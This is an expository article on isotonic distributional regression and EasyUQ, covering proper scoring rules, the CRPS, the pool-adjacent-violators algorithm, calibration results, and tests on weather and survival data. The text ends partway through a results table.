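# Tilmann Gneiting's work on isotonic distributional regression and EasyUQ

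## From a single number to a probability forecast

Isotonic distributional regression (IDR) is a statistical method that uses past cases to forecast an uncertain quantity as a full probability distribution. Alexander Henzi, Johanna Ziegel and Tilmann Gneiting developed it. They then worked with Eva-Maria Walz to build EasyUQ (Easy Uncertainty Quantification), which applies IDR to computer models that give only one number per case.

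Many forecasting models output a single number. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model, HRES, whose output for the air temperature above a given point in Poland three days ahead might be 268 kelvin, about −5 °C. Someone who has to act on this forecast also needs to know how likely 265 or 272 is. These probabilities can't be read from the number 268, but they can be estimated, at least roughly, from earlier forecasts and the temperatures that followed. Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2023) illustrate this for such a grid point in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*. They use 5,114 pairs of HRES forecasts and subsequent temperatures, from 2010 through 2016, to derive a temperature distribution for days when the model output is 268.

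Here *x* is the model output and *y* is the outcome that followed. A predictive distribution is a forecast that gives a probability to every possible value of *y*. It is usually written as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), *F*(*z*), the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *z*. For example, *F*(265) is the probability of 265 kelvin or colder, and 1 − *F*(272) is the probability of more than 272 kelvin.

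Gneiting is a statistician who studies how to make and judge forecasts of this kind. He heads the Computational Statistics group at the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies and is a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics chose him to give the 2026 Wald Memorial Lectures, one of them on the agreement between probability forecasts and outcomes (IMS, 2026).

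His case for distributions starts from regression, the standard tool for relating one quantity to another. Classical regression estimates the mean of *y* for each *x*. In *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020) object that this causes a "tremendous loss of information" and conclude that regression "ought to be distributional". For example, a day with a 90% chance of staying dry and a 10% chance of 20 millimetres of rain has a mean of 2 millimetres, and so does a day when exactly 2 millimetres of drizzle is certain. A farmer would treat the two days differently, but a regression for the mean gives them the same value. A forecaster can compute the mean, the median or the chance of frost from a distribution, but cannot recover the distribution from the mean.

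Statisticians had partial remedies before IDR. Quantile regression estimates the value that *y* stays below with a given probability, such as 10%, and can be repeated for other probabilities. But separately fitted lines can cross, so that, for example, the 30% value lies below the 10% value, which is impossible in any real distribution. Gneiting, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) illustrate this problem in the slides of their talk *Isotonic Distributional Regression (IDR)*. Another remedy is to assume a shape, such as the normal bell curve, and estimate its centre and width. This works well for temperature but badly for rain, whose distribution has a lump of probability at exactly zero and a long tail to the right.

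### Sharpness subject to calibration

A forecast of "30% chance of frost" is neither right nor wrong on any one night, so probability forecasts need a different standard from single-number forecasts. Gneiting has argued since the early 2000s that they should maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. In an early conference abstract, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues write that events with a stated probability *p* should occur with relative frequency *p*. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and it can be measured from the forecasts alone.

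Calibration is not enough because a forecaster can achieve it while knowing nothing about the day in question. Suppose a forecaster issues the distribution of all past February temperatures at the Polish grid point as the forecast for every February day there. If the climate is stable, about 90% of outcomes will fall inside the 90% ranges, as calibration requires. But the forecast is the same on the coldest day of the month as on the mildest. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such climatological forecasts are "calibrated by construction, but often lack sharpness".

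Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, quantified the contrast with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a random number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is how outcomes are distributed in the long run. The 90% intervals of the ideal forecaster contained 90.0% of outcomes, and those of the climatological forecaster 90.7%. The two were about equally well calibrated, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, compared with 4.65 for the climatological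 forecaster.

Another forecaster in the same simulation, modelled on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks at random in each round among three faulty distributions: one half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors nearly cancel over many rounds, so the 90% intervals still contain 89.5% of outcomes. Good average coverage is therefore weak evidence that individual forecasts are good.

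The theory behind the principle is also looser than its wide use might suggest. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery only conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration amounts to issuing the ideal forecast, and they deliberately left the conjecture vague. It fails under the most common definition of calibration alone, since they construct forecasts that meet this definition but are narrower on average than the true distributions. It might hold under a stricter definition. The principle has held up better as a practical guide. Gneiting and Katzfuß (2014) later restated it in *Probabilistic forecasting*, adding that the forecaster should be as sharp as possible "on the basis of the available information set". This qualifier matters for EasyUQ because a forecaster who sees only the number 268 cannot be as sharp as one who sees the whole atmosphere.

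### Scoring a probability forecast

To rank forecasters one needs a single figure that reflects calibration and sharpness together. A scoring rule *S*(*F*, *y*) supplies it, as a penalty for having issued the distribution *F* when the outcome turned out to be *y*. The rule is proper if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for all } F, G.$$

A forecaster who believes *G* expects the lowest penalty from issuing *G*. In his 2021 slides, Gneiting calls this property a "truth serum".

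Some penalties that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of frost is 70% and has to state a probability *p*. Let the penalty be the absolute difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for frost and 0 for no frost. The expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, or 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain of frost. If the difference is squared, the expected penalty is 0.21 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.30 at *p* = 1. Its minimum is at *p* = 0.7, so the forecaster does best by stating their actual belief. This squared penalty, called the Brier score, is proper.

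The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, extends the Brier score from one yes-or-no event to a whole distribution. For every threshold *z* there is an event "the outcome is at most *z*", to which the forecast gives probability *F*(*z*). The CRPS adds up the squared gaps over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

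where the indicator 𝟙{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

If a forecast puts half its probability on 2 and half on 4, and the outcome is 2, then *F* and the indicator are both 0 below 2 and both 1 from 4 upwards, so those ranges add nothing to the score. Between 2 and 4, *F* is 0.5 and the indicator is 1. The squared gap is 0.25 over a length of 2, so the score is 0.5. For a point forecast of 4, *F* is 0 between 2 and 4, so the squared gap is 1 and the score is 2. This equals the absolute error, as it does for every point forecast. The CRPS is useful here because it scores single numbers and full distributions on the same scale, in the unit of the outcome (such as kelvin or millimetres).

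If 2 and 4 really are equally likely, the point forecast 4 scores 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 1. The compromise forecast 3 scores 1 every time. The split forecast states the uncertainty and scores 0.5 whichever value occurs, half the mean penalty of either point forecast.

An equivalent formula shows where the credit comes from:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\,|Y-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|Y-Y'|,$$

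with *Y* and *Y*′ two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, which is 1 in the example. The second is half the average distance between two draws, here 0.5, and it offsets part of the penalty for spreading probability out. Spread for its own sake does not help, since it raises the first term too. In the 2007 simulation the mean CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's and 0.78 for the climatological one, so the score separated three forecasters whose intervals had almost the same coverage.

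The main alternative to the CRPS is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the outcome. Machine learning researchers tend to prefer it. But it cannot score a distribution that has no density, and the basic form of IDR produces such distributions, because it puts all the probability on values that occurred in the past. The logarithmic score is also less robust, because one outcome in a region where the density is close to zero can dominate the average. For both reasons, the CRPS is the main measure in the work on IDR.

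### Stochastic order and isotonicity

IDR needs one assumption to turn an archive of past cases into a distribution for the next one. Ziegel (2019) stated it in the ECMWF talk *Isotonic Distributional Regression (IDR)* as "If the predictions increase we expect an increase of the outcomes." Making that precise requires defining what it means for one distribution to be larger than another.

The stochastic order provides it. A distribution *G* is stochastically larger than *F* if it gives every threshold at least as high a chance of being exceeded. In terms of CDFs,

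$$F(z)\ge G(z)\quad\text{for all } z.$$

The larger distribution, *G*, has the smaller CDF because a CDF measures the chance of a value at or below *z*, and *G* produces such low values less often. On a graph, the curve of *G* lies to the right of the curve of *F*, and the two never cross. Equivalently, every quantile of *G*, whether the 5% value, the median or the 95% value, is at least as large as the same quantile of *F*.

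Isotonicity is the assumption that a larger model output goes with a stochastically larger distribution of outcomes. If *F*ₓ denotes the distribution of *y* when the model output is *x*, then

$$x\le x'\;\Longrightarrow\;F_x(z)\ge F_{x'}(z)\quad\text{for all } z.$$

For the Polish grid point, this means that a temperature of 265 kelvin or colder must be at least as likely after an output of 263 as after 268, and at least as likely after 268 as after 273. The same must hold at every other threshold.

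This is a weak assumption. HRES could run three degrees too warm every day, or report temperature on an arbitrary scale, and isotonicity would still hold as long as higher outputs went with warmer weather. The assumption also doesn't fix the shape of the distributions, which may be lopsided at one end of the range and symmetric at the other. Walz and colleagues call isotonicity a natural requirement for *x* to be a useful forecast of *y* at all.

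Isotonicity can fail when the uncertainty changes with the model output, which is common. Suppose that after an output of 268 kelvin the outcome is normal with mean 268 and standard deviation 1, and after an output of 270 it is normal with mean 270 and standard deviation 3. The chance of 265 or colder is then about 0.1% in the first case and 4.8% in the second, although the second forecast is warmer. The CDFs cross at 267 kelvin, which violates isotonicity. Any two normal distributions with different spreads have CDFs that cross somewhere. Walz and colleagues acknowledge this but expect little harm from it, because spreads usually vary only mildly. If the second standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 3, the CDFs would cross at 248 kelvin, twenty standard deviations below the mean of the colder forecast and too far out for any data to reveal. The assumption is a serious problem only where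 a higher output also brings much more, or much less, uncertainty.

### What a method needs to see

Most older ways of attaching uncertainty to a model need access to its inputs. Weather centres run ensembles, which means they start the model many times from slightly different states of the atmosphere and treat the spread of the results as a probability forecast. ECMWF's ensemble has 51 members. According to Walz and colleagues, an ensemble typically takes 10 to 15 times the computing power of a single high-resolution run, even though its members use a coarser grid. Monte Carlo dropout similarly passes the same input through a neural network many times, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and collects the results. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starts.

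Output-based methods need only past pairs (*x*, *y*). The simplest puts a normal distribution around the model output, with one fixed width estimated from past errors. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that also uses past errors, and EasyUQ are also output-based. These methods take almost no computation compared with a run of HRES, and they work even when the model's inputs are secret or too large to handle, or when the forecast is a single number from a human expert.

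The drawback of output-based methods is that they cannot distinguish between two days with the same output. If HRES gives 268 both on a settled day and on a day with a storm approaching, EasyUQ issues the same distribution for both, while an ensemble can show a narrow spread on the first and a wide one on the second. Walz and colleagues grant that input-based methods have the higher potential in principle. Whether they achieve it in practice has to be tested, since raw ensembles have their own faults and are often too narrow. Output-based methods also need a large archive, so they suit tasks that recur daily or hourly at short to moderate lead times but cannot be used for one-off forecasts, for which no archive exists.

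### Dates

The idea of IDR goes back at least to Henzi's master's thesis of 2018. The preprint appeared in 2019, and the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* published the article in 2021. The EasyUQ preprint followed in 2022, and *SIAM Review* published the article in 2024. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) introduced the potential CRPS, which uses EasyUQ to compare AI weather models with physics-based ones. *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Biegert, Resin and colleagues, 2026) reported that IDR's forecasts for new cases have a calibration fault, which earlier users seem to have overlooked.

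## How isotonic distributional regression works

IDR takes *n* past pairs (*x*, *y*), sorted so that *x*₁ < … < *x*ₙ, and produces a CDF for each pair. Of all the sets of CDFs that satisfy isotonicity, it returns the one with the lowest mean CRPS on those pairs. Because the CRPS sums squared gaps over all thresholds *z*, the search splits into a separate small problem for each threshold.

### Fitting one threshold at a time

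Fix a threshold *z* and replace every outcome with an indicator, which is 1 if *y* ≤ *z* and 0 otherwise. IDR needs a probability for each case that lies as close as possible to these indicators. Under isotonicity, a larger *x* must not make a low outcome more likely, so the probabilities may not increase from left to right:

$$\bigl(\hat F_1(z),\dots,\hat F_n(z)\bigr)=\arg\min_{\theta_1\ge\dots\ge\theta_n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\theta_i-\mathbb{1}\{y_i\le z\}\bigr)^2 .$$

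The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV), which dates from the 1950s, solves this exactly. It moves through the indicators from left to right. Whenever a value is higher than the one before it, PAV replaces both with their average. If that average is higher than the value to its left, PAV merges again, and it continues until the sequence no longer rises.

Take four cases with *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and *y* = 1, 4, 2, 3.

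| Threshold *z* | Indicators of *y* ≤ *z* | After PAV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

At *z* = 3, PAV first merges the 0 and the 1 next to it into 1/2. The last indicator, 1, is higher than 1/2, so PAV adds it to the pool and the average becomes 2/3. The estimates change only at observed outcomes, so these four thresholds are enough.

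Each position in the last column, read from top to bottom, gives one CDF. The first CDF equals 1 at *z* = 1, so it puts all the probability on 1. The second and third both take the values 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, so they put probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 on the outcomes 2, 3 and 4. The fourth puts 2/3 on 3 and 1/3 on 4. The mean CRPS of this fit is 7/24, or about 0.29. If every case had the same distribution, with 1/4 on each outcome, the mean CRPS would be about 0.63.

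The CDFs in this example have spread only because some cases with higher *x* have lower outcomes. If the outcomes had risen steadily with *x*, PAV would have merged nothing, and each CDF would have put all its probability on a single value.

The solution also has a closed form, which Walz and colleagues write as

$$\hat F_j(z)=\min_{k\le j}\;\max_{l\ge j}\;\frac{1}{l-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{l}\mathbb{1}\{y_i\le z\}.$$

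The fraction is the share of outcomes at or below *z* in a run of neighbouring cases, from case *k* to case *l*, that includes case *j*. For the second case at *z* = 3, runs that start at the first case have shares of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and runs that start at the second case have shares of 0, 1/2 and 2/3. The maximums are 3/4 and 2/3, and the smaller of these, 2/3, is the value in the table. The separate fits together form valid CDFs because raising *z* can only turn indicators from 0 to 1, so neither the shares nor the fitted value can fall.

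Most pools stay the same from one threshold to the next, so running PAV from scratch at every threshold repeats work. Henzi, Mösching and Dümbgen (2020) reuse these pools in *Accelerating the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm for isotonic distributional regression*. This cut the computing time for 10,000 simulated cases from 11.7 to 1.1 seconds. The speed-up depends on how well *x* predicts *y*. In one of their comparisons with 10,000 cases, the mean speed-up was 12.5-fold without correlation and 168.5-fold at a correlation of 0.9.

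### Forecasting a new case

The fit supplies CDFs only at past values of *x*. For a new *x* between *x*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ₊₁, IDR interpolates:

$$\hat F_x(z)=\frac{x_{i+1}-x}{x_{i+1}-x_i}\,\hat F_i(z)+\frac{x-x_i}{x_{i+1}-x_i}\,\hat F_{i+1}(z).$$

At *x* = 3.5 both weights are 1/2, so the forecast puts probability 1/4 on 2, 5/12 on 3 and 1/3 on 4. At *x* = 3.25 the third CDF would get a weight of 3/4. The formula has the two weights swapped in both the preprint and the journal article by Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting. This is evidently a misprint, because it would give a new case close to *x*ᵢ almost exactly the CDF of the other neighbour. IDR uses the nearest CDF unchanged when the new *x* is below the smallest past *x* or above the largest.

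Interpolation is the only step that uses the actual values of *x*. The fit depends only on their order, so rescaling the model output does not change the fitted CDFs.

### Optimality, calibration and convergence

Henzi and colleagues proved that exactly one set of isotonic CDFs minimises the mean CRPS on the training data. They also proved that the same set is optimal under a very wide class of other scores, a property called universality. For example, the standard score for a 90% quantile forecast is the pinball loss, which is 0.9 times the absolute error when the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 times the absolute error when it falls short. Fitting a non-decreasing sequence of 90% quantiles by minimising that loss directly cannot achieve a lower loss on the training data than the quantiles of the IDR solution. The same holds at every other quantile level, and for the probability of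 exceeding any threshold under essentially any proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events.

This matters because users care about different parts of a distribution. A flood manager might weight the CRPS towards heavy rain, while a farmer might want only the chance of a dry day. With most methods, the best fit depends on the score, so the two would need different models. With IDR, the same fit is optimal for both. The theorem does not cover the logarithmic score, and it establishes optimality only on the training data, among isotonic fits.

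By the same theorem, the IDR solution is threshold calibrated in-sample, which means that among the training cases given probability *p* for "at most *z*", exactly a share *p* had such an outcome. In the example, three cases received 2/3 at *z* = 3, and two of the three had outcomes of 3 or less. PAV guarantees this because each fitted probability is the share of outcomes in its pool that are at most *z*. The property therefore holds without any assumption about how the data arose, even if isotonicity is false.

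It does not carry over to new cases, though. In the example, the first CDF puts probability 1 on the value 1 based on a single case, and the next outcome at *x* = 1 could easily differ. Biegert and colleagues found a subtler problem caused by the pools. They evaluated each forecast CDF at the outcome that followed. For a calibrated forecast of a continuous quantity, the resulting values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Across 2 million simulated test cases, the values clustered most at 1/2, then at 1/3 and 2/3, then at 1/4 and 3/4. This happens because a pool of *m* cases can yield only multiples of 1/*m*, which include 1/2 for every second *m* but 1/3 only for every third. Histograms with the usual 10 to 20 bars mostly hide these spikes, which may be why earlier users reported good calibration.

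*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) combines IDR with conformal prediction to provide a formal guarantee for new cases. The method produces a band of CDFs that contains a calibrated one, but the user doesn't learn which one it is.

Henzi and colleagues proved that IDR's estimated CDFs converge to the true ones as *n* grows, with the largest error over all thresholds and all *x* away from the edges tending to zero. They assume that isotonicity holds, that the true distribution changes continuously with *x*, and that past cases fill the whole range of *x*. Their theorem doesn't show how fast the error shrinks, but *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and Chatterjee, 2025) gives a rate for a single predictor. The mean CRPS error, which is the squared gap between estimated and true CDFs added up over thresholds and averaged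 over the training cases, shrinks at least as fast as *n*^(−2/3), so eight times as much data cuts the bound to a quarter. This result requires outcomes within a bounded range, but it doesn't require continuity in *x* or densely spaced cases.

Madrid Padilla and colleagues describe this rate as faster than the earlier one of Mösching and Dümbgen, which is at best about *n*^(−1/3). The comparison makes the new result look better than it is, because the earlier rate is for the gap itself and the new one is for its square. The actual improvement is that the new result requires weaker assumptions.

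### Several predictors

With several predictors, two cases may have no natural order. Under the componentwise order, the pair (1, 3) is below (2, 4), but (1, 3) and (2, 2) are incomparable, so isotonicity doesn't constrain their CDFs relative to each other. An order that leaves some pairs incomparable is called a partial order, and the user has to choose one. Every added predictor removes comparisons, so the fit to the training data can only improve, as with adding variables to a linear regression. In the extreme, no two cases are comparable and each CDF puts all its probability on that case's own outcome, which is useless for forecasting. For interchangeable predictors, such as the members of an ensemble, Henzi and colleagues propose orders that ignore the labels, such as comparing the members after sorting them by size. PAV no longer applies, so Henzi and colleagues solve the least-squares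 problem with general quadratic programming. A new case gets the midpoint between the tightest upper and lower bounds that comparable past cases impose on its CDF. If it is comparable with none, it gets the distribution of all past outcomes.

These computations become slow for large archives. Subsample aggregation, or subagging, fits IDR to many random subsets of the data and averages the resulting CDFs. The averages are still isotonic, and they are smoother than a single fit. In an example with 10,000 cases and one predictor, the average of 100 fits, each to 1,000 cases, was closer to the true distributions than a single fit to all the data.

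### Simulated data

Henzi and colleagues compared IDR with four flexible alternatives on simulated data with known true distributions. In the basic scenario, *x* is uniform between 0 and 10, and *y* follows a right-skewed gamma distribution that changes smoothly with *x*. A discontinuous variant adds 10 to every outcome with *x* ≥ 5, and a non-isotonic variant subtracts 2 from every outcome with *x* ≥ 7. In the last scenario, the outcomes are Poisson counts. For each scenario, they drew 500 training sets at each of four sizes, from 500 to 4,000 cases, and tested on 5,000 new cases. The table gives the mean CRPS for the smallest and largest training sets.

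| Method | Smooth | Discontinuous | Non-isotonic | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoothing | 3.561 / 3.525 | 3.614 / 3.549 | 3.564 / 3.527 | 1.136 / 1.126 |
| Quantile regression with splines | 3.571 / 3.524 | 3.647 / 3.600 | 3.574 / 3.527 | 1.129 / 1.114 |
| Transformation model | 3.560 / 3.531 | 3.642 / 3.612 | 3.566 / 3.539 | 1.115 / 1.106 |
| Quantile random forest | 3.589 / 3.553 | 3.614 / 3.556 | 3.587 / 3.553 | 1.121 / 1.112 |
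| IDR | 3.604 / 3.535 | 3.628 / 3.540 | 3.605 / 3.536 | 1.130 / 1.109 |
| IDR with subagging | 3.595 / 3.532 | 3.620 / 3.537 | 3.597 / 3.534 | 1.128 / 1.109 |
| True distribution | 3.516 | 3.516 | 3.516 | 1.104 |

On smooth data, IDR performs worse than the methods that assume smoothness, by about 1% with 500 cases and 0.3% with 4,000. On discontinuous data, kernel smoothing and the random forest outperform IDR with 500 cases, but IDR performs best once there are 2,000. Subagging improves IDR slightly in nearly every setting.

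The smooth scenario also allows a rough check of the theoretical rate. When the number of cases grows eightfold, from 500 to 4,000, IDR's excess over the true distribution falls by a factor of 4.6, from 0.088 to 0.019. The theory predicts a factor of about 4, although it doesn't strictly cover gamma outcomes, which have no upper bound.

The differences between methods are small throughout, but IDR has the advantage of needing no tuning. The random forest did poorly until Henzi and colleagues raised its minimum node size from the default of 5 to 40.

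### Rainfall at four airports

The harder test used real forecasts of 24-hour rainfall, one to five days ahead, at the Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich airports. The 52 predictors were ECMWF's HRES forecast and its 51 ensemble members. Henzi and colleagues trained on data from 2007 onwards and tested on 2015 and 2016, about 700 days for each airport and lead time.

Meteorologists had designed the three competing methods for rainfall. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) mixes several distributions, each centred on a different forecast. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) fits a single skewed distribution whose location and width depend on the ensemble. Heteroscedastic censored logistic regression (HCLR) fits a logistic distribution, cut off at zero, to the square root of rainfall, with a width that depends on the ensemble's spread.

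HCLR had the best CRPS overall. IDR's scores were similar and often better than BMA's. In predicting whether it would rain at all, IDR and BMA did better than EMOS at all lead times and better than HCLR one and two days ahead, while HCLR was better at five days. The raw ensemble did very badly. In their 2021 slides, Gneiting and colleagues report Brier scores for it between 0.34 and 0.52, whereas a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The weather model computes rain for a whole grid box, which is rarely exactly dry even when the rain gauge at the airport is.

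This is a good result for a generic method against specialised ones, and it fits Henzi and colleagues' recommendation to use IDR as a benchmark that other methods should have to beat. But IDR trained on all available days, roughly 1,500 in London and 2,500 to 3,000 elsewhere, while BMA and EMOS used only the latest 720, which was close to optimal for them. IDR would probably compare less favourably at a station with a two-year archive.

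### Where it fails

Mild differences in spread do little harm, as with the temperature forecasts above. The CDFs of N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1.2²) cross at −2.5, and only 0.6% of the first distribution lies below that point. With 4,000 cases, IDR scored 3.536 in the non-isotonic simulation and 3.535 on the isotonic data, but the violation of isotonicity was mild, since the outcomes dropped by 2 where their standard deviation was almost 10.

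Distributions with equal means but unequal spreads are hard for IDR because their CDFs cross. Suppose *x* takes two values equally often, and *y* is N(0, 1) after the lower one and N(0, 2²) after the higher one. The CDFs then cross at 0, the middle of both distributions. The chance of an outcome above 2 is 2.3% after the lower *x* and 15.9% after the higher one. This order agrees with isotonicity, so IDR recovers both numbers, given enough data. The chance of an outcome below −2 is also 2.3% and 15.9%, but here isotonicity requires the opposite order. PAV therefore pools the two groups and gives both the average, 9.1%, which is wrong for each. The same happens at every threshold below 0, so even with ample data IDR estimates only the upper half of each distribution correctly.

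According to *Isotonic conditional laws* (Arnold and Ziegel, 2023), IDR in general estimates the best description of *y* that isotonicity allows, which equals the true conditional distribution only if that distribution is isotonic. Henzi and colleagues expect less trouble with rainfall or income, which are bounded below and skewed to the right, than with symmetric quantities.

Estimates at the edges are unreliable even when isotonicity holds. By the min-max formula, if all values of *x* differ, the CDF for the smallest *x* reaches 1 at that case's own outcome, so it gives no probability to higher values, whatever the other cases look like. Likewise, the CDF for the largest *x* gives no probability to values below its own case's outcome. In the example, the fourth CDF gives none to values below 3. IDR applies these two CDFs to every new case beyond the range of the archive, where extreme weather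 may well fall. Henzi and colleagues saw no clear harm from this in their own studies, but a fault that affects so few cases would hardly change average scores.

IDR also cannot forecast an outcome larger than any in its archive. If the wettest day in the archive had 60 millimetres of rain, the forecast chance of more than 60 is zero on every future day. Parametric methods such as EMOS and HCLR extend their fitted curves beyond the archive's largest value. Henzi and colleagues suggest this as one reason why IDR did relatively better at forecasting whether it would rain than how much. Another reason they suggest is that IDR, unlike EMOS and HCLR, did not use the ensemble's spread.

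### Censored outcomes and software

Medical studies often record an outcome only in part. If a patient is alive at the last check-up, the survival time exceeds the observed time by an unknown amount. Statisticians call such data right-censored. In August 2026, Bladt, Henzi and colleagues extended IDR to these data in *Survival Isotonic Distributional Regression (S-IDR)*. Simply replacing the shares in the min-max formula with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard estimate of a survival curve from censored data, can fail because the estimate for two groups together need not lie between the estimates for each group. In one of their examples, the true probability is 1/2 in both groups, but the pooled estimate tends to 7/16 as the sample grows. S-IDR forces each pooled estimate back into the range that its subgroups allow. Bladt and colleagues proved that a version with a minimum pool size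 is consistent under the ordinary stochastic order, and they conjecture the same for the version people would use in practice.

They applied S-IDR to the MELD score, which ranks patients on the US waiting list for liver transplants. Patients with higher scores at the time of the transplant died more often soon afterwards, but after a year and a half the estimated mortality for scores of 20 and 30 was nearly equal. The Cox model behind MELD cannot reproduce this pattern because it assumes that the ratio between two patients' death rates stays constant over time. Estimates for the highest and lowest scores rely on few patients, and S-IDR does not yet provide confidence intervals.

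The R package isodistrreg, at version 0.6.0 since August 2026, supports ordinary and censored outcomes, partial orders and subagging. There are also Python and Rust versions.

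## EasyUQ and its tests on weather and neural network output

EasyUQ, which is IDR with a model's output as the only predictor, needs a large archive of past cases. Walz and colleagues had 5,114 pairs of output and outcome for each location in their temperature test and 2,896 days in their rainfall test. EasyUQ also needs the relation between output and outcome to stay roughly the same. If a weather centre switches to a more accurate model, the archive still reflects the old model's errors, and EasyUQ's distributions will be too wide until enough new pairs have accumulated.

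EasyUQ ignores the model's inputs and handles only one quantity at a time. A user who wants temperatures for two neighbouring towns gets two separate distributions, with no information on whether both towns will be cold at the same time. *EnScale* (2025), a paper on adding local detail to coarse simulations, includes an EasyUQ baseline, and the baseline's samples are independent across locations, times and variables. Walz and colleagues suggest reordering such samples to match the dependence in past data.

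### Smooth EasyUQ

At the Polish grid point, the outcomes in the archive take just 76 distinct values, so each basic EasyUQ forecast consists of at most 76 spikes, although temperature is continuous. Smooth EasyUQ replaces each spike with a small bell curve of the same total probability, so that the logarithmic score can evaluate the result:

$$\check f_x(y)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j(x)\,\frac1h\,\kappa\!\left(\frac{y-\tilde y_j}{h}\right).$$

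Here ỹ₁, …, ỹₖ are the distinct past outcomes, *w*ⱼ(*x*) is the probability that basic EasyUQ gives to ỹⱼ, κ is the shape of the bell (the kernel) and *h* is its width (the bandwidth). In the four-case example above, the second CDF gives the outcomes 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Its smooth version is the sum of three bells with those weights.

Smoothing preserves the stochastic order. The smoothed CDF at *y* is a weighted average of the basic CDF's values around *y*, and the weights depend on κ and *h* but not on *x*. So if one basic CDF is at least as high as another everywhere, the same is true of their smoothed versions. The order could break if *h* varied with *x*.

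The kernel is either a normal curve or a Student-t curve, which has heavier tails. The choice matters most beyond the range of the archive, where the kernel alone determines the probabilities. Walz and colleagues try seven tail settings, find the best bandwidth for each, and keep the best combination.

If the bandwidth *h* were chosen by scoring the density at the training outcomes, the best value would be zero, because each outcome has its own spike and the density there grows without limit as the spike narrows. The usual remedy is to leave out one case at a time and refit, which would take 5,114 fits at the Polish grid point. Walz and colleagues fit IDR only once. For each case, they delete the spike at that case's outcome, rescale the other probabilities to sum to one, and compute the logarithmic score of the smoothed density at the deleted value. This is only an approximation, since the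 deleted outcome has still influenced the remaining probabilities, and they call it "crude". At the Polish grid point, it selects a normal kernel with a bandwidth of 0.60 kelvin.

Smoothing makes forecasts worse when the outcome isn't fully continuous. For rainfall, it moves some of the probability at zero to negative amounts. In the one-day forecasts for Frankfurt described below, smoothing raised the mean CRPS from 0.732 to 0.760, and moving that probability back to zero lowered it only to 0.745.

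Smoothing doesn't fully fix IDR's calibration fault either. When Biegert and colleagues smoothed their wind speed forecasts, the spikes at simple fractions disappeared and the mean CRPS barely changed (from 0.4397 to 0.4395), but new deviations from calibration appeared. Joining the steps of the CDF with straight lines looked better in their simulation, apart from pile-ups at 0 and 1. They regard calibrated smoothing of IDR as an open problem.

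### Temperature and rainfall

For their main weather test, Walz and colleagues used WeatherBench, a benchmark dataset for weather forecasts. They used its temperatures at the 850 hPa pressure level, roughly 1.5 kilometres up, at 2,048 grid points around the world. They fitted each method at each grid point on data from 2010–2016 and tested it on data from 2017 and 2018, which gave almost 3 million forecasts per lead time.

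The main competitor was a version of conformal prediction called the least squares prediction machine. It fits a straight line from model output to outcome and adds the past errors of that line to the new prediction. The forecast for an HRES output of 273 kelvin is therefore almost the same distribution as for 268 kelvin, shifted toward higher temperatures. EasyUQ's distributions can also change in width and shape.

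The second test used 24-hour rainfall at Frankfurt Airport, with 2007–2014 for training and 2015–2016 for testing. Conformal prediction assigns some probability to negative rainfall, so Walz and colleagues also tried a censored version that moves this probability to zero. They also censored a normal distribution of constant width around the HRES output. The table gives the mean CRPS and uses the censored versions for rainfall.

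| Forecast | Temperature, 3 days (K) | Temperature, 5 days (K) | Rain, 1 day (mm) | Rain, 3 days (mm) | Rain, 5 days (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES alone | 0.998 | 1.543 | 1.125 | 1.412 | 1.686 |
| Normal distribution around HRES | 0.748 | 1.153 | 1.013 | 1.266 | 1.401 |
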